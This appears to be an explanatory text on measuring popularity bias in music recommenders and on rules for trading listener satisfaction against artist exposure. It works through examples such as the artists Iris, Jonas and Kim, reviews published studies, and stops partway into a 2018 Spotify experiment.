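A star may get more exposure than Vera simply because listeners want to hear the star more. A test for popularity bias therefore needs a baseline, usually what listeners already play.

Let $\phi(a)$ be the popularity of artist $a$, such as the share of all listeners who have played her. For a group of listeners $g$, let $P_u$ be the artists that listener $u$ plays. The group average popularity, or GAP, is

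$$\mathrm{GAP}_p(g)=\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{u\in g}\frac{1}{|P_u|}\sum_{a\in P_u}\phi(a).$$

Replacing $P_u$ with the artists recommended to $u$ gives $\mathrm{GAP}_r(g)$, and the relative change is

$$\Delta\mathrm{GAP}(g)=\frac{\mathrm{GAP}_r(g)-\mathrm{GAP}_p(g)}{\mathrm{GAP}_p(g)}.$$

A positive value means that the recommended artists are on average more popular than the ones people play. Suppose Ana prefers obscure artists, Ben likes a mixture, and both get the same three recommendations:

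| Listener | Popularity of artists played | Average | Popularity of artists recommended | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10%, 20%, 30% | 20% | 40%, 50%, 60% | 50% | +150% |
| Ben | 30%, 50%, 70% | 50% | 40%, 50%, 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | | 35% | | 50% | +43% |

The 43% change for the group comes entirely from Ana, which the group figure alone doesn't show. Averaging the two individual changes would have given 75%, so a study has to state which of the two figures it reports. Ben's change of zero is also a little misleading, because his recommendations contain neither the big hits nor the obscure artists he likes.

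### What the earlier studies found

*Unfair Exposure of Artists in Music Recommendation* applied this test to groups of artists instead of listeners. In a sample of Last.fm data, it classed 389 artists as mainstream, 7,292 as middling and 345,124 as niche. Only about one artist in 900 was mainstream, but that group had more than 30% of all plays. The paper compared each group's average popularity in the data with its average popularity in the recommendations of several simple algorithms. Every algorithm except random choice recommended the mainstream group more than its share of listening warranted, and the other two groups less. This is decent evidence about those algorithms, but none of them was a streaming service's actual recommender.

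*Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) tested both research models and services. It tested the models on the same Last.fm sample of 3,000 listeners. The researchers hid from the models some of the artists that listeners had played. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a model ranks one of a listener's hidden artists above an artist the listener had not played.

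| Model | Accuracy | ΔGAP |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 0.961 | +2.45 |
| Multi-VAE | 0.956 | +1.98 |
| WRMF | 0.929 | +1.60 |
| Most popular artists for everyone | 0.920 | +6.17 |
| Random | 0.500 | −0.97 |

SLIM recommended artists who were almost three and a half times as popular as the artists its listeners played. Among the three models, the more accurate ones were more biased toward popular artists. This pattern doesn't always hold, since recommending the most popular artists to everyone was less accurate than all three models and far more biased.

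To test the services, the researchers created twelve simulated users and gave each an account on Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. Each account followed ten artists from a real Last.fm profile and played one song by each. The next day, the researchers recorded ten artists recommended to each account. With Spotify's popularity score, ΔGAP was 0.00 for Spotify, −0.13 for Amazon Music and +0.06 for YouTube Music. With Last.fm popularity, it was −0.22, −0.32 and −0.12, in the same order. So the services showed no clear bias towards popular artists, and the sign of YouTube Music's ΔGAP depended on which popularity score was used.

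*Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) found the same instability when measuring whether recommenders favour music from the listener's own country. The paper takes the share of local music in each listener's recommendations, subtracts its share in what she plays, and averages the differences. An earlier study of Last.fm data had found that NeuMF, a neural network model, recommended too little local music, while ItemKNN, which finds tracks similar to those a listener has played, favoured it in most countries. Matrosova and colleagues got comparable results on Last.fm data. They then trained both models on the listening of 30,000 Deezer users in France, Germany and Brazil, and both favoured local music in all three countries when recommending lists of ten tracks.

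Lengthening the list or training the models on one country at a time also changed the direction of the bias in some cases. In Germany, NeuMF was biased against local music when artists were labelled by the country where they were active, and in favour of it when they were labelled by their country of origin. These labels covered at most 76% of streams in France, and only 36 to 41% in Brazil.

Last.fm's members are part of the explanation. The ten songs its French members played most were mostly older tracks in English by bands such as Radiohead and Portishead, whereas half of the French top ten on Deezer was recent French rap. The 2020 and 2022 findings of bias in the research models both come from a single Last.fm sample, so they are less independent than they look and describe an unusual audience.

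### How bias can grow over time

A measurement taken at one time can't show what happens when a recommender learns from the plays it has caused. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated this for 366 Last.fm listeners over two years, retraining the recommender every month and varying how often the listeners followed its suggestions. At the end, listeners who followed it more spread their plays more evenly over the artists they heard. But in every simulation, each listener's plays became more concentrated over time. If we compared heavy and light users only at one time, the recommender would seem to broaden listening even though every listener's plays were becoming more concentrated.

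The narrowing also occurred when listeners ignored the recommender entirely, so the recommender can't be its only cause. When listeners chose for themselves, the simulation drew 40% of their options from the most popular items and another 40% from their past favourites, which would itself narrow their listening.

Shashidhar and colleagues built a mathematical model of a different loop, in which listeners with niche tastes leave. It has a mainstream group and a niche group. If $s_j$ is group $j$'s share of the users, $\alpha_j$ is how often its members visit (between 0 and 1), and $q_j$ is the chance that the recommender correctly identifies what a member wants, then visits change at the rate

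$$\dot\alpha_j=s_j\,\alpha_j\,(2q_j-1).$$

Listeners visit more often if the recommender is right about them more than half the time, and less often otherwise. The recommender minimizes its average error over whoever visits, so it learns most from the group that visits most. If niche listeners visit less often, it gives their tastes less weight, serves them worse and loses more of them. Under certain conditions, this provably happens once the mainstream group exceeds a threshold share of users. In one example the threshold was 35%, less than a majority.

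The threshold can also move. In another example, both groups started with visit rates of 0.5, and both rates rose at first, to about 0.60 for the mainstream group and 0.51 for the niche group. Then the threshold fell below the mainstream group's share, and the niche listeners left, even though an early measurement would have shown both groups visiting more often.

The researchers fitted the model to about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche music stopped using the service, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. The niche group also left in simulations of the fitted model. The gap is large, but it doesn't show that recommendations caused it. Niche listeners might use several services, or might have been lighter users to begin with. The simulation adds less evidence than it seems to,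 because it assumes that poor recommendations drive people away.

YouTube Music's live experiments are better evidence that the loop matters and that engineers can weaken it. In one test, Ranganathan and colleagues added a small component that learned how much of each click was due to a track's position and the listener's device, then removed it when the model made recommendations. The least-shown 20% of items appeared 9.2% more often, and engagement with music new to the listener rose by 4.7%, with no measurable loss of engagement across the homepage. However, engagement with songs and albums less than a week old fell by 3.4%. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that new releases by popular artists had benefited from the bias, while other new releases still had too little history for the model to rank them highly. Reducing popularity bias and increasing exposure for new releases are therefore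 different goals that need separate measurements.

### Matching each listener's own taste

Some people like hits. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, argue that a recommender should match each person's own mixture of popular and obscure items, including its spread. Their measure sorts a listener's recommendations by popularity and picks several cut-off points. At each point it compares the fraction $\tau_j$ of recommendations that are no more popular than the cut-off with the fraction $\hat\tau_j$ of her listening history that is no more popular. The popularity calibration error is

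$$\mathrm{PCE}(u)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\tau_j-\hat\tau_j)^2,$$

where $m$ is now the number of cut-offs. With cut-offs at 40%, 50% and 60% popularity, Ana's error is 0.19, because everything she plays is less popular than everything she is offered. Ben's is 0.04, where his ΔGAP was zero. The squaring removes the direction of the error, so Schirmer and colleagues also plot the two fractions against each other.

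They then adjusted the recommender's internal calculations for each user, towards or away from popular items. This reduced the error by 4 to 16% with little loss of accuracy. Pushing everyone away from popular items by the same amount more than doubled the error on two of the four datasets, which is a good argument against a blanket penalty on popularity. Most of the researchers work at Amazon Music, but they tested the method on restaurant and shop visits, films and beer reviews, so its effect on music is still unknown.

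The measure also takes people's existing tastes as the standard. If years of biased recommendations have led Ben to play mostly hits, a perfectly aligned recommender will keep recommending them. Artists would have no complaint under the fitness principle, but they might under a principle of fair treatment.

### Why the results conflict

The largest disagreement is between the research models, with ΔGAP values of about 2, and the services, with values near zero. Part of this difference comes from the scales used to measure popularity. Spotify's popularity score runs from 0 to 100, and the artists played by one group of simulated listeners already averaged 52.8, so ΔGAP would have been only +0.89 even if every recommended artist had scored 100. The Last.fm score avoids this ceiling, but it comes from a collection described in 2016, several years before the researchers tested the services. Artists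 who became famous in between would look obscure, which would make the services seem less biased than they were.

The services may also be less biased than the models, since they use more information and process recommendations in several stages. The simulated experiment had only twelve users with ten plays each, which is too few to tell. It is weak evidence that the services are unbiased, and the bias found in research models is weak evidence that the services share it.

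Averages and rankings can disagree on the same data. Suppose nine of the artists Ben plays each have a popularity of 1% and the tenth has 60%, for an average of 6.9%. If all ten recommended artists have a popularity of 7%, ΔGAP is about +1%, which suggests almost no popularity bias. Yet every recommended artist is more popular than nine of the ten he plays. This could easily happen in practice, because music has many obscure artists and a few enormously popular ones. It may partly explain why Schirmer and colleagues, who compare rankings, found that recommendations on three of their four datasets were overall slightly too obscure for people's tastes. But they also used a different kind of model and different kinds of items, so the choice of measure can't be the only explanation.

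Shashidhar and colleagues use "popularity bias" in another sense, to mean that niche listeners get worse recommendations and leave. This can happen even when ΔGAP is zero. For example, if someone who loves obscure jazz is recommended equally obscure death metal, the tracks have the right popularity, but the listener has no reason to stay.

### Signs of a bad measurement

Bias is often measured against a baseline, such as a person's listening history, that the recommender has already shaped. If a listener plays whatever the service recommends, their history gradually comes to resemble the recommendations, and the measured bias falls towards zero even though the recommender is determining what they hear. Matrosova and colleagues acknowledge that their Deezer data mix tracks that people chose with tracks that the service recommended. A better baseline is the songs people searched for, although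 earlier recommendations may have prompted some of those searches.

A result that relies on one dataset, one list length or one popularity score is another warning sign. Changing each of these has reversed a finding, so a careful report should show whether its results hold when they vary. It should also state the attention weights behind any exposure figure and remove fake plays before calculating anything.

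In a catalogue full of generated tracks, the most serious fault is counting by track instead of by artist. Suppose four musicians have one track each with 100 plays, and an uploader has 96 tracks with 5 plays each. Counting by track makes the uploader's music look neglected, because each track gets a twentieth of the plays of a musician's track. But the uploader has 480 of the 880 plays, more than the four musicians together. A rule that helps tracks with little exposure would give the uploader even more plays, rewarding whoever uploads most. Abdollahpouri (2020), in *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, found that standard measures of success against popularity bias often give a false picture when one looks at the separate parties, and this example shows how that can happen.

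Track counts are also misleading for new releases. A superstar's new single starts with no plays, so its count makes it look like an obscure song. Tamm, Meehan and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation*, point out that most new tracks come from artists with earlier releases. For new tracks, models that used information about the artist could score more than twice as high on standard accuracy measures as models that used only the track's content. An artist's earlier audience is therefore a better guide to a new track's popularity than the track's own play count. Counting by artist still requires some check on identity, because an uploader can divide tracks among many invented names.

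## Rules for trading listener satisfaction against creator welfare

Even with good measurements of satisfaction and exposure, a designer needs a rule for deciding what to do when raising one lowers the other. This rule, $F$, combines everyone's interests into one objective.

Suppose a service has 100 plays to divide among three artists. Iris has a match value of 0.9, Jonas 0.8 and Kim 0.3, and for now all listeners have the same tastes. If the artists get $x_I$, $x_J$ and $x_K$ plays, the expected number of plays that satisfy the listener is

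$$S=0.9\,x_I+0.8\,x_J+0.3\,x_K,\qquad x_I+x_J+x_K=100.$$

An equal split gives about 67 satisfied plays.

### Listener satisfaction alone

Maximizing $S$ gives Iris all 100 plays, 90 of which satisfy the listener. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) traces this rule to library science, where it is called the "probability ranking principle". Ranking items from most to least likely to be relevant is best for the user whenever users pay less attention to items further down the list.

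The objection is that a small difference in match value can produce a large difference in exposure. Singh and Joachims imagine six job applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. With the usual logarithmic attention weights, the men get about 1.8 times as much exposure as the women. Jonas does even worse, because he gets no plays at all despite being only slightly less suitable than Iris. If the service has overestimated Iris and underestimated Jonas, it gives every play to the wrong artist.

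Singh and Joachims suggest that books in a library, unlike job candidates, don't need strong rights against the person searching for them. By the same reasoning, the rule suits a listener's search for a particular song, or a service that owns all its recordings and has no outside creators to treat fairly.

### A weighted sum

The welfare rule introduced earlier adds a term for creators:

$$F=S+\lambda\sum_c w(E_c).$$

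The simplest choice is $w(x)=x$, which counts every play equally. But the artists' plays always add up to 100, so this adds the same $100\lambda$ to every division, and Iris still gets all 100 plays.

The units are also a problem, because there is no natural exchange rate between a play that satisfies a listener and a play that a creator receives. A service that counted exposure in minutes instead of plays would roughly triple the weight on creators without anyone deciding to. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, warn that their method depends on comparing different people's utilities, and that stand-ins for utility, such as clicks, must make those comparisons meaningful.

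A concave function, one that rises ever more slowly, solves the first problem. With $w(x)=\sqrt{x}$, an artist's first 10 plays add 3.2 to the creator term, while going from 80 to 90 adds only 0.5. Moving plays from Iris to Jonas now raises total creator welfare, and the rule keeps moving them until the gain no longer outweighs the lost listener satisfaction.

With $w(x)=\log x$, the best division makes $v_c+\lambda/x_c$ equal for every artist, where $v_c$ is the match value. A trade-off weight of $\lambda=1$ gives Iris 89 plays, Jonas 9 and Kim 2, and 88 plays satisfy listeners. With $\lambda=10$ they get 52.8, 34.5 and 12.7, and about 79 satisfy listeners. Another advantage of the logarithm is that changing plays to minutes only adds a constant, so the division stays the same, but using the logarithm doesn't determine what $\lambda$ should be.

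The logarithm gives many plays to poorly matched artists because it puts no limit on the value of an artist's first play. With $\lambda=10$, Kim would get 9 plays even with a match value of 0. Using $\log(x+10)$ instead would give Kim about 4 plays at a match value of 0.3 and none at 0.

Do and colleagues apply concavity to listeners as well. Their welfare function is

$$W=(1-\lambda)\sum_u\psi(S_u,\alpha_1)+\lambda\sum_c\psi(E_c,\alpha_2),\qquad
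\psi(x,\alpha)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha}&\alpha>0\\ \log x&\alpha=0\\ -x^{\alpha}&\alpha<0\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ now runs from 0 to 1. Lowering $\alpha_1$ gives more priority to badly served listeners, and lowering $\alpha_2$ does the same for little-heard creators. This matters because helping artists could otherwise fall hardest on a few listeners with unusual tastes. On Last.fm data, lowering $\alpha_1$ from 1 to −2 made listeners' satisfaction more equal but reduced the total.

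### An exposure floor

A floor maximizes satisfaction while guaranteeing every creator a minimum:

$$\max_\pi\;S\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_c\ge f\ \text{ for every creator } c.$$

With a floor of 10 plays, Iris gets 80 and the other two get 10 each, for 83 satisfied plays. With a floor of $f$ plays, the number of satisfied plays is $S=90-0.7f$, so raising both guarantees by one play reduces satisfied plays by 0.7.

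Biswas, Patro and colleagues, in *Toward Fair Recommendation in Two-sided Platforms*, compare the exposure floor to a minimum wage. They argue that forcing equal exposure could ruin recommendations and give producers less reason to improve. A minimum guarantees every producer some exposure and leaves the rest to competition.

Their algorithm, FairRec, works for $m$ listeners, $n$ artists and lists of $k$ places. The largest minimum that all artists could have is $mk/n$ recommendations, rounded down. The service picks a fraction $\gamma$ of it, and FairRec makes

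$$\ell=\left\lfloor\frac{\gamma mk}{n}\right\rfloor$$

copies of each artist. Listeners then take turns, each receiving the artist they like best among the remaining copies, and never the same artist twice. When the copies run out, or a listener has no permitted choice left, a second phase fills the remaining places with each listener's favourites and no limit on copies.

Biswas and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side, provided that $k<n\le mk$. No listener would prefer another listener's list to her own once the best artist on that other list is removed. This holds because listeners take turns choosing. A listener chooses in one round before anyone else chooses in the next, so she likes her choice at least as much as any of theirs, and only another listener's first choice can make her envious. For creators, every artist appears at least once, and at least a fraction $1-\ell/(m+1)$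 of them get the full $\ell$ recommendations.

These guarantees are weaker than they sound. The Last.fm dataset in the experiments has 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists, so with lists of 20 the highest possible minimum is two recommendations per artist. About 99.9% of artists are guaranteed that many, but two recommendations won't support a career. With lists shorter than ten, there aren't enough places for every artist to appear once. Freedom from envy is also judged only by comparing listeners with each other, so they could all have equally bad lists. In the experiments, however, FairRec's recommendations suited listeners nearly as well as ordinary recommendations did.

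A floor can sometimes be met without reducing listener satisfaction. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) describes an earlier result by Greenwood and colleagues for services that show each listener one item. If there are 1,000 listeners and ten artists with different fans, every artist can reach 100 people who like that artist best. Kim's floor lowers satisfaction because everybody prefers Iris. Seputis and colleagues found that differing tastes no longer prevent this loss in longer lists, because the later places already hold weaker matches. With ten recommendations per listener, the highest possible floor reduced average satisfaction by 15 to 25%. They used film ratings, Amazon reviews and simulated data, so the figures may differ for music.

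Their own rule combines the floor with protection for groups of listeners. Let $L_g$ be the average fraction of satisfaction that group $g$ loses compared with its best possible lists. The recommender solves

$$\min_{\pi,\tau}\;\tau+\frac{1}{qG}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max(L_g-\tau,\,0),$$

where $G$ is the number of groups and $q$ is the fraction to protect. With ten groups and $q=0.2$, this minimizes the average loss of the two worst-served groups. A further constraint keeps sales above a chosen fraction of their maximum.

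Seputis and colleagues report that moderate floors raised simulated sales, but that result gives a streaming service little reason to expect the same. In one simulation, floors helped by steering buyers away from items that would sell out, and songs don't sell out. In the other, the researchers acknowledge having assumed that less popular items were worth more.

The floor suits a service that selects which artists to admit, such as the independent-music service Muhlenbach described. It is risky where anyone can upload, because Kim keeps the 10 plays no matter how poorly the music suits listeners. FairRec also treats each product as a separate producer, so an artist with more tracks gets more guarantees.

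### Exposure in proportion to match value

Singh and Joachims developed an approach called fairness of exposure, in which better matches earn more exposure without taking all of it. In its best-known form,

$$\frac{E_c}{q_c}=\frac{E_d}{q_d}\ \text{ for all creators } c,d,\qquad q_c=\sum_u v_{uc},$$

where $q_c$ is the creator's match value summed over listeners. Iris gets 45 plays, Jonas 40 and Kim 15, and 77 satisfy. Singh and Joachims wrote the rule for groups, such as male and female applicants, and a group of one gives this version. It resembles Broome's principle of satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, if suiting listeners is what gives an artist a claim.

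Saito and Joachims (2022) point out in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* that nobody has justified making exposure proportional either to match value or to its square. Squaring the match values would give the artists 52.6, 41.6 and 5.8 plays and raise the satisfied total to 82. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) instead steers exposure towards a target distribution fixed in advance, aiming to give every provider an equal chance of exposure. A fixed target makes the choice easier to see, but the target itself still needs to be justified.

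The rule also carries over any bias in the match values. Biswas and colleagues note that if the model overrates popular artists, proportional exposure reproduces the same inequality.

Proportional exposure can even reduce listener satisfaction while making exposure less equal. Suppose three listeners each have a different favourite artist, with a match value of 1. One of these artists, Lena, also has a match value of 0.5 for the other two listeners, and all other match values are 0. If everyone hears their favourite for an hour, satisfied listening totals 3 hours and exposure is equal. But Lena's match values add up to 2, against 1 for each of the others, so proportional exposure gives Lena an hour and a half and the others 45 minutes each. Satisfied listening falls to 2.75 hours. Do and colleagues prove that proportional exposure can do worse on both satisfaction and equality of exposure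 than every concave rule in their family. In their construction, the loss of satisfaction approaches one sixth.

Proportional exposure is sometimes impossible. With the logarithmic weights used earlier, the last place in a three-track list draws 23% of the attention, so Kim can't get as little as 15% if every list contains all three artists. Singh and Joachims suggest adding other items to widen the range of possible exposures.

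Proportional exposure is a reasonable choice when match values are reliable and creators accept them as a measure of merit. A new service with little listening data should avoid it.

### The worst-off creator first

Another rule maximizes the smallest exposure:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_c E_c.$$

For Iris, Jonas and Kim, this means equal shares and 67 satisfied plays. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* (2020) explains a refinement called leximin, which breaks ties between divisions with the same minimum by comparing the next-worst-off creator, then the next. Do and colleagues show that their welfare rules approach leximin as $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ fall without limit.

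The rationale is that whoever has least needs help most. However, the rule would allow any loss of listener satisfaction in order to raise the minimum slightly. Biswas and colleagues tested a crude version that always recommends the least exposed artists. Exposure became almost equal, but satisfaction fell sharply, and some listeners lost much more than others.

The result also depends on how "worst-off" is defined. If an artist's welfare depends on satisfied plays instead of exposure, the rule gives Iris 19.5 plays, Jonas 22.0 and Kim 58.5, so that each has 17.6 satisfied plays. Kim gets most of the plays because Kim's music suits listeners least, and total satisfied plays fall to 53. The rule might work for a showcase of competition finalists, all of whom a jury has already judged worth hearing.

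### The generalized Gini index

A less extreme rule gives every creator some weight, and more to those with less exposure. Sort the creators so that $E_{(1)}\le E_{(2)}\le\dots\le E_{(m)}$ and maximize

$$F=S+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}g_j\,E_{(j)},\qquad g_1\ge g_2\ge\dots\ge g_m\ge 0.$$

This is a generalized Gini welfare function, which Do and Usunier (2022) adapted to recommenders in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*. Putting all the weight on $g_1$ gives the worst-off rule. With $g_j=(m-j+1)/m$ (weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for three artists), maximizing the creator term is the same as minimizing the Gini coefficient, because total exposure is fixed.

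For the three artists, this rule changes the allocation abruptly as $\lambda$ rises. Below 0.3, Iris gets all 100 plays. Between 0.3 and 1.1, Iris and Jonas get 50 plays each, Kim gets none, and 85 plays satisfy the listener. Above 1.1, all three get equal shares. The jumps occur because each play moved from Iris to Jonas loses 0.1 satisfied plays and gains $\lambda/3$ until the two are level, so if the gain outweighs the loss for one play, it does for all of them. With many listeners whose tastes differ, the jumps should be much smaller.

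The weights have the advantage of being easy to interpret. A service can give extra weight to the tenth of its artists with the least exposure, or use the same kind of function for the worst-served quarter of its listeners. This approach would suit a public broadcaster with an agreed target for inequality.

On Last.fm data with 2,500 artists, Do and Usunier's method achieved higher total satisfaction at a given Gini coefficient than the methods they compared it with, as one would expect, since only theirs optimizes the Gini coefficient directly. In the experiments by Do and colleagues, the concave welfare rule did best when they measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, but a rule that penalizes the standard deviation did best when they measured it by the standard deviation. These experiments show that the algorithms work, but not which measure of inequality a service should care about.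 Both papers also treated estimated match values as the truth.

### The Nash product

Multiplying creators' welfare, instead of adding it, avoids the need for a common scale. Saito and Joachims maximize

$$F=\prod_c I_c,\qquad I_c=\sum_u\pi_u(c)\,v_{uc},$$

where $\pi_u(c)$ is artist $c$'s share of listener $u$'s plays, and $I_c$ is therefore the artist's satisfied plays. Doubling the scale of one artist's welfare doubles the product for every possible division, so the best division stays the same. The product is also zero if anyone gets nothing.

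Iris, Jonas and Kim again get equal shares, because their match values only multiply the product by a constant. The rule does better when tastes differ. In an example from Saito and Joachims, two listeners each hear one of two songs. One listener has match values of 0.8 and 0.3 for the songs, and the other has 0.5 and 0.4.

| Rule | Satisfied plays, song 1 | Satisfied plays, song 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
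| Listener satisfaction alone | 1.30 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Proportional exposure | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Nash product | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Random choice | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Under proportional exposure, song 2 does worse than it would under random selection. It would also do better with song 1's places, since $0.3\times1+0.4\times0.3=0.42$. Maximizing the Nash product matches each song with the listener it suits best relative to the other song, but lowers listener satisfaction slightly further.

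Saito and Joachims prove that, when each list has one place, maximizing the Nash product ensures that no song would do better with another song's places and none does worse than under random choice. For longer lists, these guarantees hold approximately if every song has enough near-equivalents, as the songs of Vera and the other folk guitarists would. In simulations with the most severe popularity bias, about 40% of items did at least 10% worse than random under proportional exposure, and 80% did when only listener satisfaction was maximized. Maximizing the Nash product avoided such losses, but listener satisfaction fell as the bias grew.

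To give listeners more weight, Saito and Joachims raise each artist's term to the power $q_c^{\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the three artists get 45, 40 and 15 plays, the same as under proportional exposure. With $\beta=2$, their plays are proportional to the square of their merit. Choosing $\beta$ therefore means deciding how exposure should depend on merit, which the Nash product was supposed to avoid.

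The Nash product can also include listeners. If all listeners together count as one party alongside the three artists, the artists get 36.9, 35.1 and 28.0 plays, and about 70 plays satisfy the listener. If 100 listeners with one play each count as separate parties, Iris gets over 90 plays, and about 88 plays satisfy the listener. The Nash product doesn't need a common scale, but its outcome depends heavily on how many parties are counted.

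This rule suits marketplaces where creators care who their audience is. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) applies it to services that recommend two groups of people to each other, and gives a case where maximizing total welfare leaves someone envious. Most musicians are less particular about who hears them, although a band touring Germany would prefer German listeners.

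### The Pareto frontier

A division of plays is Pareto-efficient if no other division makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. When artists are considered individually and each wants more plays, every division is Pareto-efficient, because giving one artist a play always takes it from another. Researchers therefore usually reduce the creators' side to one number, such as the smallest exposure or the Gini coefficient. They then plot the Pareto frontier, which is the highest listener satisfaction achievable at each value of that number.

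| Rule | Iris | Jonas | Kim | Satisfied plays | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener satisfaction alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum with logarithm, $\lambda=1$ | 89.4 | 9.0 | 1.6 | 88.1 | 0.58 |
| Weighted sum with logarithm, $\lambda=10$ | 52.8 | 34.5 | 12.7 | 78.9 | 0.27 |
| Floor of 10 plays | 80 | 10 | 10 | 83.0 | 0.47 |
| Proportional exposure | 45 | 40 | 15 | 77.0 | 0.20 |
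| Worst-off creator first | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.00 |
| Generalized Gini, $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 1.1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 85.0 | 0.33 |
| Nash product, artists only | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.00 |
| Nash product, listeners as one party | 36.9 | 35.1 | 28.0 | 69.7 | 0.06 |
| Nash product, $\beta=2$ | 52.6 | 41.6 | 5.8 | 82.3 | 0.31 |

If creator welfare is measured by the smallest exposure any creator gets, the Pareto frontier is the line $S=90-0.7f$, and the exposure floor is on it. Proportional exposure is below the line, because a floor of 15 plays would also give Kim 15 but satisfy 79.5 plays instead of 77. If creator welfare is measured by the Gini coefficient, the floor is no longer on the frontier, because splitting the plays between Iris and Jonas gives both a lower Gini coefficient and more satisfied plays, although Kim gets nothing. A claim that a method "reaches the Pareto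 frontier" therefore means little unless the reader knows how creator welfare was measured.

Do and colleagues use a stricter standard that looks at all creators and listeners. It relies on the generalized Lorenz curve, which shows running totals instead of the shares shown by the ordinary Lorenz curve. Each group has its own curve, and a policy is Lorenz-efficient if no other policy raises either curve at some point without lowering one of them elsewhere. They prove that maximizing their welfare function gives a Lorenz-efficient policy whenever $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are below 1 and $\lambda$ is strictly between 0 and 1. Because of diminishing returns, any change that raised one curve without lowering the other would also raise welfare, so a policy that left room for such a change could not be the maximum.

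Do and Usunier prove that generalized Gini functions for both listeners and creators can reach every Lorenz-efficient policy, and that they reach only those policies if the weights strictly decrease. Sums of concave functions can't reach them all. For example, the logarithmic rule never gives Iris and Jonas 50 plays each, because it always gives Iris more plays than Jonas and always gives Kim some. The Gini weights can reach some policies only in a tie with others. The 80, 10 and 10 division is one of these, so a designer who wants it should set a floor.

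These theorems exclude surprisingly little. If $U_1$ is the least-heard artist's plays and $U_2$ is the total for the two least-heard, then whenever Iris has at least as many plays as Jonas, and Jonas at least as many as Kim,

$$S=90-0.5\,U_1-0.1\,U_2.$$

Any change that raises the artists' curve lowers satisfaction, so every division in this order is Lorenz-efficient, from giving Iris everything to equal shares. But the standard excludes the version of the worst-off rule that gave Kim 58.5 plays, because swapping Kim's plays with Iris's leaves exposure exactly as unequal and raises the satisfied total from 53 to 76.

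So the designer still has to decide how many satisfied plays Kim's exposure is worth. For a large streaming service, a concave sum with an offset, such as $\log(x+10)$, seems the best starting point because it can leave out music that suits nobody, which a floor can't. It also makes each trade-off explicit. With $\lambda=10$, one more play for an artist who already has 10 counts as much as half a satisfied play, and anyone who finds that too generous can argue for a smaller $\lambda$.

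## Running such a rule on a streaming service, and what it costs listeners

A working recommender chooses tracks for one listener at a time, in a fraction of a second and without knowing who will open the app next, whereas the designer in the example of Iris, Jonas and Kim could hand out 100 plays at once. Engineers can bring creators' interests into the recommender's choices by changing the labels the model learns from, by re-ranking its recommendations just before the listener sees them, or by using a bandit, a system that learns from each response as it arrives. Researchers at Spotify have published experiments with all three.

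### Labels, re-ranking and bandits

A model usually learns from labels such as 1 for a finished track and 0 for a skipped one. To favour emerging artists, engineers could raise the label for their finished tracks to 2. The model's scores would then include the preference, with no extra computation when the listener opens the app. But the preference can be much stronger than it looks. An emerging artist's track that the listener has a 50% chance of finishing would score 1.0, while a star's track with a 90% chance would score only 0.9. Engineers would also have to retrain the model to change the preference.

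Re-ranking changes the order of the model's recommendations without changing the model, so a service can adjust the weight at any time and use a different one for each playlist. In *Mostra*, Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) give the example of two Spotify playlists, Fresh Finds, which features up-and-coming artists, and All Out 90s, which offers familiar music. But re-ranking can't help an artist whose tracks never became candidates. Other parts of the system may also undo it, as happened to YouTube Music's boost for recent releases. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that the model, which trains continuously on the last four weeks of logs, also learns to reverse part of such a boost.

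A bandit (the name comes from slot machines) tries out recommendations, records how listeners respond, and gradually favours the ones that work. This gathers evidence about songs nobody has played yet, but some listeners get worse recommendations while it learns. It also needs feedback sooner than subscription cancellations can provide it. *Carousel Personalization in Music Streaming Apps with Contextual Bandits* (Bendada, Salha and Bontempelli, 2020) presents a bandit designed for Deezer's carousels, the rows of albums or playlists that people swipe through. Its model allows for feedback that arrives late and in batches. For carousels of new releases, Ranganathan and colleagues cite research in which simpler predictions often did as well as bandits, which learned too slowly for a rapidly changing pool of music.

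A service that hasn't settled on a trade-off weight should probably start with re-ranking, because it is the easiest of the three to reverse.

### The 2018 experiment

In *Towards a Fair Marketplace* (2018), Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues studied the trade-off between relevance to listeners and fairness to artists in music streaming. The recommender chose a playlist for each listener, and a playlist counted as fair if its artists came from many levels of popularity. Very few playlists were both highly relevant and highly fair, according to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021).

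The researchers wanted to compare many policies without running a live test of each, so they estimated satisfaction from logs. The usual technique is to give more weight to the logged recommendations that the new policy would make more often:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x_t)}\,r_t.$$

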